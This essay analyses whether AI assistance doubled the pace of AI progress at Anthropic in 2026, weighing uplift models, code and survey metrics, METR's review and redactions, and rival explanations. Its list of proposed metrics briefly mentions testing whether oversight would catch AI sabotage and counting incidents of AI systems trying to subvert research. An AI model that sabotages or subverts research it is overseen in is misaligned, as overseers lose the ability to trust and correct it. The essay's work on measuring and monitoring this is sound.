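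A Cobb-Douglas function also assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. Suppose instead that research output is the harmonic mean of labour and experiment compute, which makes each input much less useful without the other. Unlimited labour would then only double research output. Doubling overall progress without more chips would require efficiency to improve 2.5 times as fast, so AI labour could not achieve it alone.

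Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that recent events rule out the strongest versions of the view that compute limits research, because AI labour has made progress about twice as fast while the growth of compute has not accelerated. He still thinks a shortage of chips could hold research back later. But he assumes that AI labour caused the doubling, so his argument is not evidence that it did.

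### Why the required uplift keeps rising

Cotra's 4x to 9x is what it takes to double the speed of progress at first. Sustaining that speed takes more, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. In the past, hiring and new chips offset this well enough to keep progress steady. A company moving at twice the old speed reaches the harder ideas earlier, while its staff still grows at about the old rate, so the help from AI has to keep increasing.

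Suppose efficiency normally triples every year and each doubling makes further gains 1.5 times as hard. After six months at double speed, efficiency is 1.7 times what it would have been, and gains are about 1.4 times as hard to find. With equal weights, sustaining double speed then takes about 8 times the normal level of labour instead of 4, and after a year it takes about 14 times. Sustaining triple speed takes 9 times the normal level at first and more than 30 times after six months.

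Cotra estimates about 10x for Anthropic after several months of faster progress, but calls the figure very uncertain. At 10x, each researcher gets as much done as if they could think, read, talk and type ten times as fast. Hiring ten times as many people would help much less, because they would have to coordinate and often wait for one another. Cotra notes that 10x is surprisingly close to the roughly 12x that Anthropic's staff informally report from the latest internal models. But other reasonable assumptions give estimates from about 3x to more than 30x, so the match is weak evidence that AI caused the doubling.

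The required uplift falls if research has become easier for reasons other than AI. Davidson points out that part of the recent speed-up came from methods such as reinforcement learning, which brought more progress for the same effort. If efficiency is improving three times as fast as before, but would have improved 1.5 times as fast without AI help, then AI has to supply only a factor of two, which takes a 4x uplift instead of 9x.

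Finding that AI did not cause a speed-up is only partly reassuring. Davidson observes that if extra effort from AI explains less of the speed-up, the same effort must be producing more progress than before. Automated researchers would benefit from that too, so the feedback loop would be stronger once they took over the work.

### An estimate from merged code

Analysts can also work in the other direction, from a measured change in researchers' output to a change in the pace of progress. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa used Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per person between 2021–2024 and the second quarter of 2026 to estimate researcher uplift.

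If coding took up a share β of researchers' time before AI and code output has risen by a factor M, the simplest model gives an uplift of M^β. Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable, and assumes AI helps only with coding. With M = 8, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8x. It would be 1.9x if researchers had spent 30% of their time coding, and 4.3x if they had spent 70%.

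The simple model also assumes that researchers still spend the same share of their time on code. Kwa found that relaxing this hardly matters:

- If extra code is of little use without more ideas and analysis, researchers will have moved away from coding. Merging eight times as much code in less time means coding about 23 times as fast, and the saved hours go into other work. The uplift is 2.75x.
- If code can replace much of the other work, researchers will have moved towards coding. They then need to code only about five times as fast, and the uplift is 2.9x.

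The results are this close partly by luck, because the effect of shifting time almost cancels out when output rises by a factor near e², or about 7.4, and here the factor is eight.

AI probably speeds up routine code more than important code. Allowing for this lowers the range to 2.3–2.7x, and Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x. If AI also made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate would rise from 2.8x to 3.2x.

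The value of eight times as much code is harder to determine. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. In an early-2025 trial by METR, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Adjusting for this with Kwa's rough central value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4x and the uplift to about 2x. Some of the new code is also barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for watching AI agents run and a complete redo of a project's statistics for one sanity check. If much of the extra code went into Anthropic's products, that code did little for research.

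Kwa was giving his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. His colleague Nate Rush objected that an earlier draft relied too heavily on a single metric. Rush suggested that AI might write 1.5 times as many lines for the same purpose and about half of the code might have very little value. That would leave about 2.5 times as much real code, and an uplift of only 1.6x in the simple model. Kwa replies to the general worry by pointing to the trend. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times by the second quarter. The newest models do not seem much wordier than earlier ones, so wordiness probably explains little of the recent rise.

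Kwa guesses that an uplift of about 3.5x would double the pace of Anthropic's research. His formula uses a labour weight of 0.55, proposed by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and gives a research pace about 1.8 times as fast for an uplift of 2.8x. Kwa compares this research speedup directly with Anthropic's twofold threshold, but in Cotra's chain, doubling the pace of research is not enough to double overall progress. If efficiency supplied half of past progress, a 3.5x uplift would make overall progress only 1.5 times as fast, and Kwa's central estimate of 2.5x would make it about 1.3 times as fast. His figures therefore suggest that AI was helping Anthropic's researchers a good deal by mid-2026, but not that it had doubled progress.

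### What input measures count

Companies now publish several figures, including merged code, on how far they have automated their research. These figures all measure the effort that goes into research, but the pace of progress also depends on how many chips are available for experiments and how hard the remaining problems are.

| Measure | Recent figure | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per contributor | 8x the 2021–2024 level (Anthropic, second quarter of 2026) | How useful the extra code is |
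| Agent-workdays per human workday | 3.1 (OpenAI, mid-August 2026) | How an agent's day compares with a person's |
| Share of research led by AI | 26% (Anthropic, August 2026) | Whether the research gets done sooner |
| Uplift reported by staff | About 4x (Anthropic, spring 2026) | Whether staff can judge their own speed |

OpenAI's agent-workdays count agents working in parallel, and adding parallel agents helps less than making each researcher faster. The total may also come mostly from a minority of users. According to Kahn, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of computing a day on agents in mid-August, while researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI started tracking it in January 2025. That number is closer to measuring research output than agent-workdays are, but a company can run more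 experiments and learn less from each. Researchers also still delegated very little high-level planning to agents.

The 26% comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and the company put the share at under 1% in February. A share like this can be a poor guide to speed. Suppose a project contains a fixed amount of work, and AI does its part instantly while people do the rest at their usual pace. Automating 26% of the work makes the project 1.35 times as fast, 50% makes it twice as fast, and 90% makes it ten times as fast. Going from 90% to 95% doubles the speed again, though the share rises by only five percentage points. If AI is slow, or if everyone is waiting for chips, the share can rise without any speed-up. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. Even if that proves right, the share alone won't be enough to tell how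 fast progress is by then.

Surveys come closest to asking the right question, because staff can take all of their work into account. But people are poor judges of their own speed. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them about 20% slower. Those developers were less used to AI than Anthropic's staff are now, so the size of their error may not apply to Anthropic's staff.

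Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal 4x uplift would leave Anthropic as well off as if its technical staff had no AI but could do four hours of work in every hour without tiring. The post calls an uplift that large very unlikely. Employees who answer "4x" may be thinking only of the tasks they give to AI, or of tasks they would never have done by hand.

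Survey questions about whether AI can replace staff have similar problems. Of the 18 people Anthropic surveyed about Mythos Preview, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four more gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic suspected that both numbers would fall if it discussed the question with respondents, as happened with the previous model, but it did not do so this time. METR (2026) judged the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report to be little evidence about the overall risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions, the framing, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

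### Fourteen metrics for research automation

Since every single measure has gaps, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that companies track fourteen of them together. The list, published in March, covers how far companies have automated research, how fast AI is progressing, and whether people can still oversee the work. It has four groups:

- **Experiments:** tests of AI on research tasks, comparisons with people and with mixed teams, tests of whether oversight would catch sabotage, tests for misaligned behaviour, and gains in compute efficiency.
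- **Surveys:** staff views on AI use and productivity, and the role of AI in high-stakes decisions.
- **Records of daily work:** how researchers spend their time, how many defects reach AI-written work, and incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research.
- **Company data:** the number of researchers and the spread of their performance, how the company divides its compute, the share of research spending that goes on compute, and which actions AI systems may take without approval.

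Chan and colleagues link five of the fourteen metrics to AI progress, mostly to compare safety research with other research. Only compute efficiency tracks the pace of progress directly, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it does not distinguish between causes. A gain could come from better algorithms, better data or larger training runs.

Several other metrics could help narrow down the cause. If a company's agents used a growing share of its compute while its customers' share stayed flat, ordinary business growth would be a less likely explanation. Software could record whether researchers were spending less time writing code and more time directing and checking AI. Headcount would show how much of the acceleration hiring might explain. Publishing these figures alongside a capability index would give outsiders a much better basis for judging a company's claims about AI's contribution,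 though the figures still wouldn't show how fast the company would have moved without AI.

Chan and colleagues also warn that most of the metrics lag behind events and that progress may be far out of proportion to automation. AI could do nearly all of the research while one remaining human task, such as choosing the research direction, still limited the pace. Automating that last task would hardly change the metrics but could speed up progress dramatically. Companies would also collect most of the data themselves and might understate automation to avoid government intervention. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent organisations help check the figures and that governments set up confidential reporting for the most sensitive ones.

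Comparisons between teams with and without AI come closest to measuring cause and effect, because a company can randomly choose which teams or tasks get AI. But such trials cover only short, separate tasks, and they become harder to run as AI becomes more useful. Kwa reports that METR could no longer run a randomised trial like this because developers so strongly preferred to work with AI.

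## Judging the twofold threshold at Anthropic in 2026

In February and August 2026, Anthropic published risk reports on its own models. METR reviewed the section on automated research in both reports, the second time as part of an eleven-week study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met its twofold threshold, but outsiders still disagreed about whether AI had caused a doubling.

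### The February report

In the first report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Much of its evidence was private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal tests of AI research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the staff survey, which Anthropic only summarised.

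In May, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The survey was weak evidence, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR's more important objection was that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it, which is the case the twofold threshold is meant to detect.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the report. By May, however, its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. The lack of such reports is decent evidence because anyone can pay to use Opus 4.6, but it would be poor evidence about a model that only Anthropic's staff can use.

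METR recommended a larger survey with different framing and finer-grained answers. It also asked Anthropic to publish other measures that would give earlier warning of progress.

### Just under a factor of two

The second report came out on August 14 and covered February to July. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence than before. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company's best task-based tests had saturated. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude was writing a "large majority" of its merged code and that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

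The private version, which METR read, was less definite than the public version, which said only "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR derived a multiplier of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

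METR's criticism seems fair, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any published measurement of acceleration. Suppose the estimate had a standard error of 0.3, which would be unusually precise. The chance that the true figure was at least 2 would then be 46%. If Anthropic had good reason to think the estimate was too high, and its best guess was 1.8, the chance would still be 25%. The public wording was defensible as a best guess, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the call was.

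The policy also covers a doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet observed. With the estimate this close to two and AI taking on more of the research every month, the company needed a good reason not to expect a doubling. It may have had one, because the August figure compares the speed of research with and without AI, and research can go twice as fast without doubling overall progress.

METR published its review of the August report on November 5. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. The two judgements are compatible because the threshold is an early warning, which should come while the risk is still low.

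### METR's access

METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, so the study took about half a year of one person's work. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

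Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026, described METR's access as "employee-like". Anthropic had promised stronger outside assessment the month before. The access went beyond what METR had expected, according to Brinsa, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, so it relied on Anthropic's own test results for them.

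METR took no payment, only free access to Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that criticising Anthropic's redactions could affect its future access to companies. A paid auditor has a similar problem, but a company unhappy with METR can simply stop inviting it.

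Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about this. The division doesn't affect the acceleration multiplier, but it matters a good deal for whether safety research can keep up.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where progress is easiest to measure. METR said it would not be surprised if the true multiplier were closer to 1.3 or 3.

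### The 1.9x estimate

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as during the baseline period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the assumptions it tried fitted the data about equally well.

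The assumption matters this much because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. The newest models' scores are therefore the most sensitive to it, and those scores determine the later slope.

Both ranges lie entirely above 1, which is good evidence that the index has been rising faster. The evidence that its pace has doubled is much weaker, because 1.6 and 2 both lie well inside both ranges.

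### Why unreleased models raised the estimate

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up rose from 1.5x or more in the late-September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7x in a later card for a Haiku model. METR's estimate rose to 1.9x because it included additional internal models. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Mythos Preview brought a one-off jump and that progress then continued at its old rate. Anthropic took this view of the released models in September.

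The internal models make that account much less plausible. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong commenter redrew METR's graph and put the later trend at 29 points a year. Dividing that by 1.9 gives an earlier trend of about 15 points a year. If the only change had been a jump of 5.8 points, the size Anthropic originally measured for Mythos Preview, the index would have risen by about 21 points in the year after October 2025, whereas METR's trend line rises by 29.

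A few models can make this much difference because the latest points have the most influence on a fitted slope. Over a year, 1.7 times the old pace comes to 26 points and 1.9 times comes to 29. Newer models a few points above the public trend would be enough to raise the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9.

METR dated each unreleased model by the day when most Anthropic employees could start using it. This puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline, but the comparison is entirely fair only if the earlier period also includes internal models, because a company's best internal version is usually somewhat better than the one it sells. On METR's graph, two unreleased models share dates with released ones and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which dprkay takes to mean that they are different versions of the same underlying models.

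At the new pace, that gap equals about three weeks of progress. If the earlier period included only released versions and the later one ended with an internal version, the mismatch would add about 0.1 to the multiplier over a year. That is half the difference between 1.7 and 1.9, but far too little to explain the whole speed-up.

A mixture of the two accounts is also possible. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well. If the index rose at 15 points a year until Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview in late February, jumped by 5.8 points, and then rose at 1.63 times the old pace, it would gain about 27 points in the year, only two fewer than on METR's line. Anthropic's 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 alone was almost 11 points wide, so the scores can't show which account is right.

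However, the two accounts lead to different conclusions about the threshold. The present rate is close to double the old rate on METR's line, but about 1.6 times the old rate on the mixed account, with the rest of the year's extra progress coming from the jump. dprkay assumes the newest unreleased model also belongs to the larger Mythos class because it scored so well. If it does, model size may still be contributing to the trend.

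### Why the estimate falls to 1.4x

When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9x to 1.4x. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations.

One possibility is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would make the earlier pace look too slow and the later pace too fast. Suppose the scores for October 2025 were 4 points too low. Correcting them would cut the gain over the following year from 29 points to 25 and raise the earlier pace from about 15 points a year to 18. The multiplier would fall from 1.9 to 1.4.

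The other explanation is that other developers have tuned their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic has. Their high scores would then make hard benchmarks look easier than they are, which would understate Claude's progress on them. In that case, 1.9x would be the better estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving.

The second explanation is convenient for a company that wants its models to look good, but it could still be right. METR suspected that Anthropic had trained Mythos 5.1 on tasks like the NanoGPT speedrun, which is slight evidence against this explanation. Testing models from several developers on new problems that none of them could have trained on would help settle the question. If Claude's lead grew on such problems, the 1.4x figure would probably be too low.

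Neither explanation has clear public support, so quoting 1.9x without also mentioning 1.4x seems unreasonable. Lorica mentions the drop to 1.4x and still considers METR's central finding significant. METR did not rely on the index alone, and most of its other evidence is private.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but this is a subjective guess that METR calls substantially uncertain. METR thinks other factors probably played a large role when the speed-up began in late 2025, so AI would have become the main cause during the year.

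The interviews suggest one way this could have happened. A researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. If implementation was the bottleneck, faster coding would speed up research directly. But another employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of it came from AI.

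The staff's estimate that AI made them about 12 times as fast came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. METR treated it as very loose evidence. That seems right, because people could see their colleagues' votes and the question was about their own work, not the company's progress.

For now, AI mostly helps people do research. According to METR, AI working alone can't yet produce major advances in the core parts of training a model, although researchers spoke of "signs of life". A research group could still move much faster if AI wrote and ran nearly every experiment while people chose them all.

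Anthropic's policy requires only that automation be a plausible and substantial cause, so the 80% figure doesn't have to be accurate. If AI accounted for only 40% of the speed-up, many people would still call that substantial. The condition would fail if AI's share were very small, which is roughly what one sceptic suspects.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report without METR's agreement. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and could disclose when a redaction had affected an important finding. METR said it could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

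The public report includes a table of evidence METR could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the material METR could not describe. Cotra adds that the redactions cover METR's reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause.

The estimates of algorithmic progress may be the biggest loss for outsiders. Outsiders could have used them to check a disputed number, since the estimates could have shown, without relying on the AECI, whether methods were improving faster. Without them, outsiders have to judge the speed-up mainly from one index whose scores come largely from private benchmarks.

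Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason has some merit, because a detailed account of how it doubled its pace would be useful to any competitor trying to do the same. But Anthropic was deciding how much secrecy was necessary while also benefiting from it. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

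The hidden evidence may not settle the question. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying a stronger case than it could publish. He also supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the full version.

METR's previous expectations make its conclusion that the pace had doubled slightly more credible, because they make confirmation bias less likely. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

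### The verdicts in November

In the same week that METR published its assessment, Anthropic addressed the threshold in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Anthropic's view then changed quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Verdict |
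|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Anthropic, public risk report | Research is significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
| Early November | Anthropic, S-1 | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR | Models from July had plausibly crossed it |
| November 6 | Cotra | It looks as though Anthropic has already crossed it |
| November 9 | Anthropic, system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, though this is uncertain |
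| November 10 | Anthropic, later securities filing | The company has met it |

The last two verdicts are less contradictory than they look, because Anthropic judged only one model in the system card. In the later filing, it also counted what it expected from future models, as the policy allows.

New progress is unlikely to explain why Anthropic went from saying it "may imminently meet" the threshold to saying it had met it. At 29 points a year, the index rises by little more than half a point in a week. Anthropic probably reconsidered its evidence or how to apply the policy, perhaps in response to METR's report. It had reasons both to avoid and to make the claim, since crossing the threshold brings new obligations but faster progress may appeal to investors.

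Cotra reached her verdict by comparing METR's findings with the policy's wording, without having seen the unredacted report. She summarizes the threshold as requiring progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI automation as a plausible cause. METR's estimates of roughly twice the old rate and an 80% share for AI appear to satisfy both conditions.

The comparison with the fastest rate is the weakest part of her case. METR's baseline is Anthropic's pace from March 2024 to October 2025, which METR warned may have been an unusually slow stretch for the company. If so, the fastest sustained rate was higher than the baseline, and progress has not doubled relative to that fastest rate. The policy also requires progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect today without significant help from AI. If hiring and better methods caused a fifth of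 the speed-up, that expected rate has risen too.

METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, but the threshold concerns aggregate capabilities. METR says it is uncertain how far the gains apply to broader work. If Anthropic's models had improved more slowly at open-ended tasks, a doubling on the index would overstate how much faster they were improving overall.

Finally, the trend has to seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Cotra argues that it could, because better models would speed up researchers further, and warns that naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. According to Lorica, METR saw nothing obvious that would stop progress from speeding up even more in the coming year. This supports Cotra's view, but finding no obvious bottleneck is weaker evidence than a positive reason to expect acceleration, and Anthropic redacted the details of METR's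 analysis.

### The sceptical case

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled in late 2025 but questions the cause. The public index had already shown a similar doubling for the industry's frontier in 2024. When nostalgebraist looked at each company separately, that earlier speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed nothing comparable until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled.

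People usually attribute the 2024 speed-up to reinforcement learning for reasoning models, not to coding agents, so nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic simply got the same benefit a year later. If AI research agents had doubled the pace again, we might expect the industry's frontier to be moving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, OpenAI and Anthropic have each sped up about twofold, at different times.

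This explanation fits the public scores at least as well as METR's. It also fits METR's view that factors other than AI were important in late 2025, and its warning that Anthropic's earlier pace may have been unusually slow. A company that adopted an important method late would look slow before adopting it and fast afterward.

The missing second speed-up at OpenAI is weaker evidence, because OpenAI's agents did less work than its human researchers until June 2026, and their effect might not have appeared in its released models by November. Nostalgebraist's account also has to explain why the pace is still high a year later, which it can do because OpenAI's faster trend lasted too. But METR claims that the main cause changed during 2026, and the public scores are not enough to confirm or rule that out.

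The two explanations predict different slopes for Anthropic's future models. OpenAI's progress sped up once and then continued at a roughly steady rate. If the same thing is happening at Anthropic a year later, its slope should stay near 29 points a year. If Anthropic's models are increasingly driving their own development, the slope should steepen as they improve. Anthropic's next few frontier models should therefore be better evidence about the cause than any further analysis of the existing ones.

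## The same progress judged under different definitions

The table applies Anthropic's 2x and OpenAI's 5x thresholds to each combination of metric and baseline. It compares only speeds, not their causes. The index row mixes the industry's public scores with Anthropic's own, and the generations row covers OpenAI.

| Quantity counted | Baseline before 2024 | 2024 baseline | Fastest sustained rate without AI help |
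|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | Cannot be computed from public data, because developers keep current training compute secret | Cannot be computed, for the same reason | Cannot be computed, for the same reason |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Cannot be computed, because the old and new estimates use different methods | Cannot be computed, because published estimates average over several years | Cannot be computed, because Anthropic redacted METR's estimates |
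| Capability index | 1.9x from April 2024, then roughly 2x to 3.6x from October 2025. 2x met from October 2025, 5x not met | 0.7x for the industry in 2025, 1.9x for Anthropic in October 2026. Neither met, though 2x is within the error | 1.6x or about 2x for Anthropic in October 2026. 2x depends on when AI help became significant, 5x not met |
| Time horizon | 1.5x to 2.1x by spring 2026. 2x disputed, 5x not met | 1.1x to 1.4x by spring 2026. Neither met | Cannot be computed, because METR's old task suite topped out in May 2026 |
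| Model generations | 1.1x by score, 5.0x by name. Neither met by score, both by name | 0.6x by score, 1.8x by name. Neither met | 0.8x by name since June 2026. Neither met |

If an analyst filled the effective compute row by assuming that each additional point on the index requires multiplying compute by the same factor, the row would just repeat the index row.

Even a company with full records has to choose between two ways of calculating gains in algorithmic efficiency. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates them with invented numbers. In the first, a 2026 model uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, a gain of 3.3x. In the second, the company tries the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ operations, and the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, a gain of 2.5x.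 A company that used the second calculation for its baseline and the first for the present would find a 1.3-fold speed-up that came entirely from switching calculations. Davidson asks companies to publish the data behind both.

In the time-horizon row, rounding alone can change the verdict. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about 10x a year, against about 3x before 2024, which makes the multiplier log 10 / log 3, or 2.1. But the old doubling time of seven months works out to 3.3x a year, which lowers the multiplier to 1.9. The 2024 column depends on which estimate of that year's doubling time one uses. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gives about 185 days, while Kwa and colleagues got 143 days from the 2024 models. Dividing these by METR's recent doubling time of 129 days gives multipliers of 1.4 and 1.1.

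METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the results useful. Progress would look much smaller under a threshold that counted only work of this kind. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

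Figures from inside companies support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with horizons for real work at an 80% success rate. The benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. This difference in growth changes the multiplier, whereas a constant ratio between the horizons would not.

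The generations row counts model names without accounting for how much each model improved. GPT-4 followed GPT-3.5 after 364 days, by Epoch AI's dates, and OpenAI's main models since o3 have arrived every 73 days on average, five times as fast. But on the public index, OpenAI gained 7.2 points a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and about 8 a year from o3 to GPT-5.2, a multiplier of only 1.1.

The step from o1 to o3 gained 4.5 points and took 132 days. OpenAI's next gain of that size, from o3 to GPT-5.2, took 239 days, or 0.6 times the speed. These small differences are well within the error in the scores, but they don't support a fivefold speed-up. In the last column, the fastest three steps before OpenAI's agents overtook its staff in June 2026 averaged 54 days, and the three steps since then have averaged 69.

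### The public index against its pace before April 2024

Epoch AI fitted this trend to the best scores among 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. Only 17 of them set a new record. A program tried 5,000 dates for the bend, fitted two joined lines for each, and kept the date with the smallest errors, April 8, 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it:

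15.5 / 8.3 = 1.9 (1.85 before rounding)

Epoch AI refitted the lines to resampled versions of the data to see how much the result depended on particular models. The 90% interval for the ratio was 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date was March 2023 to August 2024. If the error is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, there is a little under a 40% chance that the pace at least doubled.

A company using this baseline could not have known in April 2024 that it was close to a twofold threshold, because the later slope comes from models that did not exist yet.

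### Anthropic's index against March 2024 to October 2025

METR's estimate of 1.9x for Anthropic has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Repeating the same calculation gives a little under a 40% chance that the pace doubled. The 2024 break in the public index and the 2025 break in Anthropic's are almost equally strong evidence of a doubling. People judge them differently mainly because hardly anyone thinks AI researchers caused the 2024 break.

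Replacing METR's average baseline with the fastest sustained rate can lower the multiplier. On the public scores, Claude models gained 12.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which roughly covers METR's baseline period. The fastest three steps in that period averaged 15.2 points a year. If Anthropic's index has the same proportions, the multiplier falls from 1.9 to 1.6 (1.9 × 12.5 / 15.2). Those steps ended in February 2025. If the period without significant AI help ended earlier, in October 2024, the fastest rate was 11.6 points a year and the multiplier is about 2.

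Anthropic's policy also requires progress at double the rate it would expect today without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI speeds up progress by about 1.7x. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale gives this figure, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. On that estimate, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.15 times its old pace without AI, and its present rate would be less than double that. Lifland and colleagues still consider 1.7x alarming and place it five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

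### Chaining the two

The period after Epoch AI's bend almost coincides with METR's baseline. If progress sped up 1.9-fold in April 2024 and another 1.9-fold in October 2025, it is now running at

1.9 × 1.9 = 3.6

times its pace before April 2024. On the unrounded figures, the product is 3.5. If the two errors were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 2 to 6.5, so even a fivefold speed-up would be within range.

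The result is only a rough indication, because one factor describes the industry's frontier on a public index and the other describes Anthropic's models on a largely private index. As nostalgebraist points out, OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once, and the lead passed from one to the other.

A total can accelerate when none of its parts does. In Todd's example, the combined revenue growth of the leading companies rose from 3.2x in 2024 to an annualised 8x in 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3–4x a year and Anthropic about 10x, and total growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the revenue increased. Under this kind of threshold, that change counts as a multiplier of 1.8.

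Using the same set of models for both factors gives smaller products. For the whole industry, METR's second factor is 1.4, so the product is 1.9 × 1.4, or 2.7. For Anthropic alone, the public scores rose by 11.6 points a year from Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus and by 12.5 over the following period, so the first factor is only 1.1 and the product is about 2. The 11.6 figure rests on two models with very wide error bars. Still, all three versions of the product are at or above 2 and well below 5, which is more than either factor shows by itself.

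### Which choices matter most

If the rate of progress doubles in a year, a choice that changes the multiplier by a factor of f moves the crossing by log f / log 2 years. The table uses actual dates where they are available and this formula elsewhere.

| Choice | What it changes | Shift in the crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline before April 2024, or March 2024 to October 2025 | Progress reaches 1.9x in 2024, or only in 2025–2026 | Up to two and a half years (actual dates) |
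| Multiplier of 2 or 5 | The speed required | 16 months (converted) |
| Breakpoint for Claude Mythos Preview | 1.86x, 2.00x or 4.3x in April 2026 | At least 6 months (actual dates) |
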